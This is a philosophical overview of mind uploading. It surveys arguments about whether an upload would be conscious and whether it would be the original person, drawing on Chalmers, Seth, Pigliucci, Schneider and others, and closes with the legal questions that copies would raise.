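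Others have since made the case in more detail. Seth and Schwitzgebel both draw on Rosa Cao, who argues that a neuron's function depends on its chemistry. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at a vast number of places inside itself as well as at its surface. Seth also cites a 2023 study suggesting that neurons fire some spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A device with no metabolism would not need to do this, but to match the neuron it would still have to fire at the same moments. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could match a real one closely enough.

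Functionalists can reply that a substitute has to copy only the relevant details, but Pigliucci says we don't know which details those are. Functionalists can also say that practical obstacles don't matter in a thought experiment. Seth answers that we learn little about the actual world by imagining something that the laws of nature may rule out.

A complete emulation might avoid some of these problems. Its nitric oxide would be simulated along with everything else, so no device would have to detect the real chemical. An accurate emulation might also be possible even if silicon neurons were not. But Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious depends on the half-silicon brains in between, so he would need another argument if nobody could make them.

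Schwitzgebel offers an argument that doesn't depend on replacing neurons. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so there are probably other intelligent species. They are unlikely to share our neurobiology in every detail, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the only conscious ones, so the fine details of human neurons are probably not essential to consciousness. Schwitzgebel accepts that this doesn't show silicon chips could be conscious, because all the conscious species might share some feature that chips lack. Searle, who allowed that Martians might have minds, could agree with all of this.

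### Is uploading a kind of dualism?

Pigliucci also argues that anyone who thinks human consciousness could exist without human biology is a dualist. Dualism is the view that the mind is separate from the body, as in Descartes's theory of an immaterial soul. According to *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading*, Pigliucci says in the chapter that dualism "has no place in modern philosophy of mind".

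The post replies that uploading requires only the dualism of software and hardware, which everyone who runs Windows accepts. Another post on the same blog, *the dualism of mind uploading* (2014), distinguishes several kinds of dualism, of which Descartes's is only one. This is a fair answer to the charge of dualism, because functionalists can hold that a mind, like a program, always needs a physical system to run on, but that the system doesn't have to be a brain.

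The comparison does not show that brains have anything like software. Engineers design computers so that the same program will run on different machines. Seth argues that there was no evolutionary reason for a brain's activity to be separable from its material, and that we find no such division when we look inside a brain.

The charge is also odd to bring against Chalmers, who does believe that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. His dualism does not commit him to accepting uploading. A dualist could hold that only living brains give rise to consciousness, and a physicalist who is a functionalist could accept uploading.

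### Does consciousness depend on being alive?

Pigliucci says the brain's material may matter to consciousness but doesn't say how. Seth tries to explain how it could. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living things can be conscious, which is a bolder claim than Searle's. He doesn't think that all living things are conscious or that life has to be carbon-based.

Seth starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and corrects its mistakes. Perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals. The brain makes similar predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to keep the body in good condition, and Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from these predictions. Each cell also works to keep itself alive. Living things are autopoietic: they continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary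 with their surroundings. A computer produces outputs but doesn't build or maintain itself in this way. Seth suspects that experience grows out of this work of staying alive. If so, an ordinary computer would lack what experience needs, even if it ran a perfect model of a brain.

Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of linking life and mind, but says nobody has properly explained why something that doesn't maintain itself couldn't be conscious. He also thinks a machine could be autopoietic, and imagines a solar-powered robot that finds its own energy, replaces faulty parts and repairs its shell. A functionalist could add that self-maintenance is a kind of organization, so engineers could copy it too. This reply works better for the robot than for an emulation in a data centre, where simulated cells would maintain only simulated membranes and technicians would maintain the computer.

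The essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* objects that Seth sometimes writes as if machines could be conscious only if running the right computations were enough to make them conscious. Some functionalists think consciousness depends on a kind of organization that isn't computational, and a machine might have that too. An upload made of artificial neurons might then be conscious even if a program on an ordinary computer could not be.

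Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2025, depends on a distinction between roles and realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking easily when struck, and its realizer in a wine glass is the structure of the glass. Computational theories identify consciousness with a role. Block argues that their defenders have neglected the possibility that consciousness also depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. He seems more flexible about materials than Seth. According to Carroll's introduction on Mindscape, Block is open to different chemical reactions supporting consciousness if they did the same sort of physiological work.

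One obvious objection is that these mechanisms may themselves be computational, in which case an emulation could include them by modelling the brain in finer detail. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block replies that if we look at lower and lower levels of the brain, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. But the same is true of a laptop, so this doesn't show that consciousness depends on that lower level. Block would need a case in which the mechanism changes, its role stays the same and experience changes too. The person's own reports would stay the same along with the role, so they could neither reveal such a case nor reassure a functionalist that nothing had been lost.

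## Would the upload be you or a new person?

Even if an upload would be conscious, Pigliucci thinks that anyone who chose destructive uploading would die. His example is Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who travels by transporter, a machine that takes him apart in one place and produces a Kirk in another. According to *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading*, Pigliucci finds it self-evident that Kirk dies every time he uses the transporter.

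On this reasoning, if the transporter built a second Kirk without harming the first, the first would still be Kirk and the second would be a copy. Killing the original afterwards could not turn the copy into him. Pigliucci applies the same argument to uploads. He asks how destructive uploading could fail to be suicide if it differs from nondestructive uploading only in that the original dies (p. 128 of the collection, quoted in Danaher's review for IEET).

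Pigliucci presents this as a simple answer to a problem that philosophers have made needlessly intricate. As Danaher points out, Chalmers had already made the same argument. He imagines that technicians uploaded Dave yesterday and left his brain and body intact, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
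2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist has to reject one of them. Chalmers does not think the argument is decisive, because each premise can be disputed and he has another argument for the opposite conclusion. He leans towards optimism, but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

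### Can one person become two?

One way to reject the second premise is to adopt the closest-continuer theory, on which you survive as whichever later being is most closely connected to you, provided the connection is close enough. While BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer. If the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the best candidate left, and Dave survives as him. This answers Pigliucci, because BioDave's absence is then a real difference between the two cases.

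The drawback of the closest-continuer theory is that Dave's survival depends on things that have nothing to do with DigiDave. Suppose DigiDave wakes up in another city, and a technician back at the clinic forgets to destroy Dave's brain. The theory then implies that DigiDave is a new person, though he would be exactly the same in every other way. Chalmers expects some people to find this unacceptable.

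The first premise has critics too. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, complains that the argument puts BioDave's judgment above DigiDave's. DigiDave remembers going to the clinic and is sure the procedure worked, while BioDave is equally sure it failed. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on BioDave's word, but BioDave also has Dave's brain and body, so it is hard to deny that he is Dave.

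A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog explains why they can't both be Dave. They would then have to be the same person as each other, but one of them could die while the other lived on.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat nondestructive uploading as fission. In the standard example, surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, and each half keeps working and retains much of the original's character. Neither resulting person has a better claim to be the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that the original is not identical to either of them, but is related to both in the way that matters in survival. If uploading is like this, Pigliucci could be right that DigiDave is not numerically identical to Dave, but Dave would have no more reason to fear destructive uploading than to fear going on living.

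Fission does happen in nature. According to the Practical Ethics post, about one early embryo in 200 splits into identical twins, and neither twin is numerically identical to the original embryo. But an embryo has no memories or plans, so we can't infer from twinning whether a person should be content to continue as two people.

A skeptic can also deny that uploading is much like splitting a brain. After the surgery, each patient has half of the original brain, but after uploading, BioDave has all of it and DigiDave has none. The two Daves have equal claims to be the original person only if psychological continuity determines identity, and the skeptic doesn't accept that.

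Parfit's view may also have more troubling implications than he thought. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers leans towards the view that there are no deep facts about survival, only various connections between earlier and later selves. He suspects that this would leave us with no good reason for the special concern we have for our own futures, though he finds that concern impossible to give up. He says that if we came to care about our uploads as we do about our future selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. But this would be partly because ordinary survival is less than we supposed.

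### One percent a month

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts with gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with silicon circuits that do the same job. Call the result after one month Dave₁, after two months Dave₂, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀. A 1 percent change seems unlikely to turn Dave into someone else, so Dave₁ is Dave, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on up the series. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

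A skeptic who thinks Dave dies during the process could say that one of the replacements kills him. Chalmers answers as he did about consciousness, by dividing the replacement into smaller steps until the skeptic has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. If so, ordinary cell death might already have killed us without our noticing.

A more promising answer is that survival comes in degrees. The argument has the same form as the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, though removing them all does. Perhaps Dave survives to a large degree as Dave₁ and hardly at all as Dave₁₀₀. Chalmers replies that this gives no reason to think Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving throughout. The matter in our brains also changes over the years, and we don't usually think this is gradually killing us.

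A skeptic who says that silicon makes the difference needs to explain why it would end a person's life when new biological matter does not. Loss of consciousness can't be the reason, because we are assuming here that the replacements preserve it. Someone who believes that a person is essentially a living organism has another reason, though most philosophers don't hold that view.

Chalmers also argues from the continuity of experience. Suppose Dave stays awake while tiny devices replace his neurons over a few hours. No single replacement interrupts his consciousness, so he has one stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers takes that as very strong evidence that Dave is the same person throughout. In his 2012 reply he was more cautious, allowing that one stream might conceivably begin with one subject and end with another.

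Danaher says that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading and so gives no reason to think Chalmers is wrong about identity. This is a serious gap, because Pigliucci's argument from copies does not apply to gradual uploading. In Chalmers's example, Dave is uploaded over 100 months, and there is never a second Dave who could be called the original.

Chalmers then tries to extend the result to ordinary destructive uploading. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes months, he can presumably survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, and it is not obvious why Dave would survive all the slower replacements but not that one.

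Chalmers thinks the pessimist should answer that the stages in between are essential. Most people would say that a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but that an exact duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Similarly, each new part of Dave's brain works alongside the old parts before those are replaced, which never happens when technicians scan a brain and build a model elsewhere. Chalmers warns that the ship may be a poor guide, because whether it is "the same ship" seems partly a question about words, unlike whether you will be alive tomorrow.

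This answer lets someone accept both of Chalmers's arguments up to the last step and hold that Dave survives gradual uploading but not scanning and copying. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene 2016) rejects that combination, while Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends it as rational. The view's weak point is speed, because if gradual uploading is shortened from hours to an instant, it must at some point stop preserving Dave. That cutoff is less arbitrary than it sounds, since Chalmers says that when the surgeons replace large enough chunks at once, it becomes less clear that consciousness continues from one moment to the next.

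### Objects that jump

Corabi and Schneider argue that the person in the computer after a destructive upload would not be the person who was uploaded, because persisting objects don't jump from one place to another. A chair that gets from Australia to the United States passes through the places in between, but a person who uploaded destructively could be in Australia with a biological body at one moment and in an American computer the next. Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual uploading.

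Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, use Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, uploads his mind and is astonished to wake up still in his old body. They say he should have been suspicious, because his brain never moved, the new Jake is made of entirely different stuff, and a computer file could go to several places at once, which a single object of everyday size doesn't do.

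In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gives examples of objects that can move from one place to another without passing through the space between. Yale University moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century, and he imagines that an official decree moved it instantly. Computer databases can also move this way.

These examples refute a rule about all objects, but universities and databases are not much like people. A university can move by decree because people decide what counts as the university, but no decree could move Dave. A database is made of information, which can be in many places at once. Corabi and Schneider could limit their rule to physical things such as brains and animals, but they would then have to show that a person is that kind of thing.

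They say that even gradual uploading must include a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into existence. Chalmers answers that they have misunderstood the procedure. The system keeps running as it goes from fully biological to 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and so on. If its parts end up in a different place, they get there one neuron at a time.

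Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved continuity of consciousness, it could do so in two places at once, so continuity could not guarantee that there was only one person. Chalmers replies that duplicating someone this way is harder than it sounds, because each new part has to be connected to the remaining brain. Two sets of parts connected to the same brain would probably form a single system. If they later separated, the result would be another case of fission, which is puzzling whether or not uploading is possible.

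### A novel or a painting?

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that a person could be uploaded only if people are abstract objects. A fax machine sends only information, which a machine at the other end uses to mark a different sheet of paper. If a manuscript burns after someone has faxed it, the novel survives because any copy of the text is the novel, whereas a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are. Uploading also sends only information, so you could survive it only if you are like the novel rather than the painting.

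Most theories of personal identity assume that a person is like a painting, one particular thing that could be copied, whether that thing is a soul, an animal or a mind with certain memories. If people are instead like novels, there is no original to distinguish from the copies, and BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave in the way that two paperbacks are both *Moby Dick*.

Goldwater objects to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that "gradual uploading" is not uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it, since nobody receives a fax. Similarly, someone with a silicon brain is a cyborg with some parts changed, and we can't infer from this whether a person could survive as transmitted information. A footnote credits Pigliucci with a similar criticism, so Danaher's complaint that Pigliucci ignores the gradual case may be a little unfair.

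The distinction supports the pessimist's claim that gradual replacement differs from scanning and copying, but it doesn't show that gradual replacement could never produce an upload. If the devices in Dave's brain send their processing to a computer outside his skull, they still replace his parts one at a time, as Goldwater requires, but he ends up running on that computer.

Goldwater doesn't say whether people are abstract, but Mark Walker, in another chapter of *Intelligence Unbound*, proposes that they are in at least one sense. The word "noon" contains two tokens of one letter type, *o*. Similarly, a person could be a type with many possible tokens, of which BioDave is one and DigiDave another. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that uploading raises no harder problems about identity than the imaginary body swaps philosophers have long discussed. He accepts that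 the token does not survive uploading, but thinks the survival of the type may be worth the loss.

Mandik also compares minds to novels, on the grounds that much of what we think and want is abstract. You can want a boat without wanting any boat in particular. But this shows only that a thought can be about something general, and the thinking might still be an event in one particular brain. Schneider objects that minds, unlike abstract things, have locations, cause things and change. At best, she says, a mind is a running copy of a program, which is a physical thing. Goldwater suggests in reply that abstract things can change, since authors can revise a book, and that an abstract person could act through a body, much as people who believe they are souls say they can run by moving their bodies.

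A stronger reason to doubt the view is that, if Dave is only a type, killing BioDave would not kill Dave as long as DigiDave was still running. This would probably not reassure BioDave. Walker's version avoids the worst of this problem by counting the token's death as a loss, but it then implies, as Pigliucci argues, that the individual who enters the clinic does not survive.

### Wang's dilemma

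Wang (2026) argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that uploading fails whether or not the upload is conscious. An unconscious upload would continue nothing worth continuing, while the consciousness of a conscious upload would belong to "it" and not to "me".

The argument depends on the idea of mortal computation, which is computation so closely adapted to one piece of hardware that it ends when the hardware fails. Wang thinks consciousness is like this, in that it needs a constant flow of energy, depends on the peculiarities of one brain and its history, and declines as the brain does. On this view, a computer program that could run on any suitable machine would lack these features and so would not be conscious. A machine that had them would have its own peculiarities and history, so any consciousness it had would be its own.

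Wang applies this to gradual uploading too. Even if each replacement were tiny, together they would destroy the particular physical system that Dave's consciousness depends on. A natural objection is that ordinary changes in the brain would then kill us too. Wang answers that a living brain repairs and regulates itself as its parts change, whereas engineers would be replacing that self-maintaining system from outside.

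This gives the skeptic a reason to treat silicon parts differently from new biological ones, which the earlier answers did not. But Wang does not say how much outside replacement a person could survive, and the argument needs a limit unless a single artificial neuron is fatal. The second half of the dilemma also assumes that a consciousness cannot pass from one physical system to another. Chalmers uses his gradual case to argue that it can. Someone who accepts Parfit's view could instead agree that the upload's consciousness is not "mine" and ask why that matters.

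### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 1,000 people answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die, and 28 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive.

Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40 percent choosing death and 35 percent survival. The traveller arrives with a biological brain, so some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubts about whether an upload would be conscious. The survey did not collect respondents' reasons or separate gradual uploading from scanning and copying. Only 19 percent favoured a biological view of personal identity, against 44 percent for a psychological one, so many of the pessimists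 must have had a reason other than the biological view.

### Who gets the house?

In his 1999 review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, Searle imagined making a thousand or a million copies of himself and asked who would then get to vote, own his house, be married to his spouse and hold his driver's license.

If the copies are new people and Searle is still alive, most of these questions are easy to answer. He keeps his house, his marriage and his license. Chalmers says it is similarly natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, though DigiDave presumably has some rights too.

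If DigiDave is a conscious person, then whether or not he is Dave, he has the same claim as anyone else not to be switched off or forced to work, and to keep what he earns. But he would start life in an odd position, because he would remember buying a house and getting married but would have no house or spouse. Dave could give him money but could not transfer the marriage, because Dave's spouse did not agree to marry DigiDave.

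The pessimist would say that Dave died in the destructive upload and that his spouse is widowed. DigiDave might inherit the house if Dave left it to him and the law allowed uploads to inherit. Some people might choose to upload even if they believed this. Goldwater notes that a person could want a digital clone to look after their family, even without expecting to survive as the clone.

The other theories of identity make the legal questions harder. If uploading is fission, BioDave and DigiDave have equally good claims to be Dave's successor, and Chalmers finds it uncomfortable to ask whether they have equal rights. They could divide Dave's savings but not his marriage. If both are tokens of one type, both are Dave, so identity can't settle who gets the house. Gradual uploading leaves only one claimant, but a court that considered the process fatal would have to choose a date of death before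 it could settle the estate.

Voting would be a problem even if every copy were clearly a new person. A million new adults would ordinarily get a million votes, so whoever paid for the copies could swing an election, at least until the copies' opinions diverged. A government might therefore limit copying, or make new uploads wait to vote, without denying that they were people.
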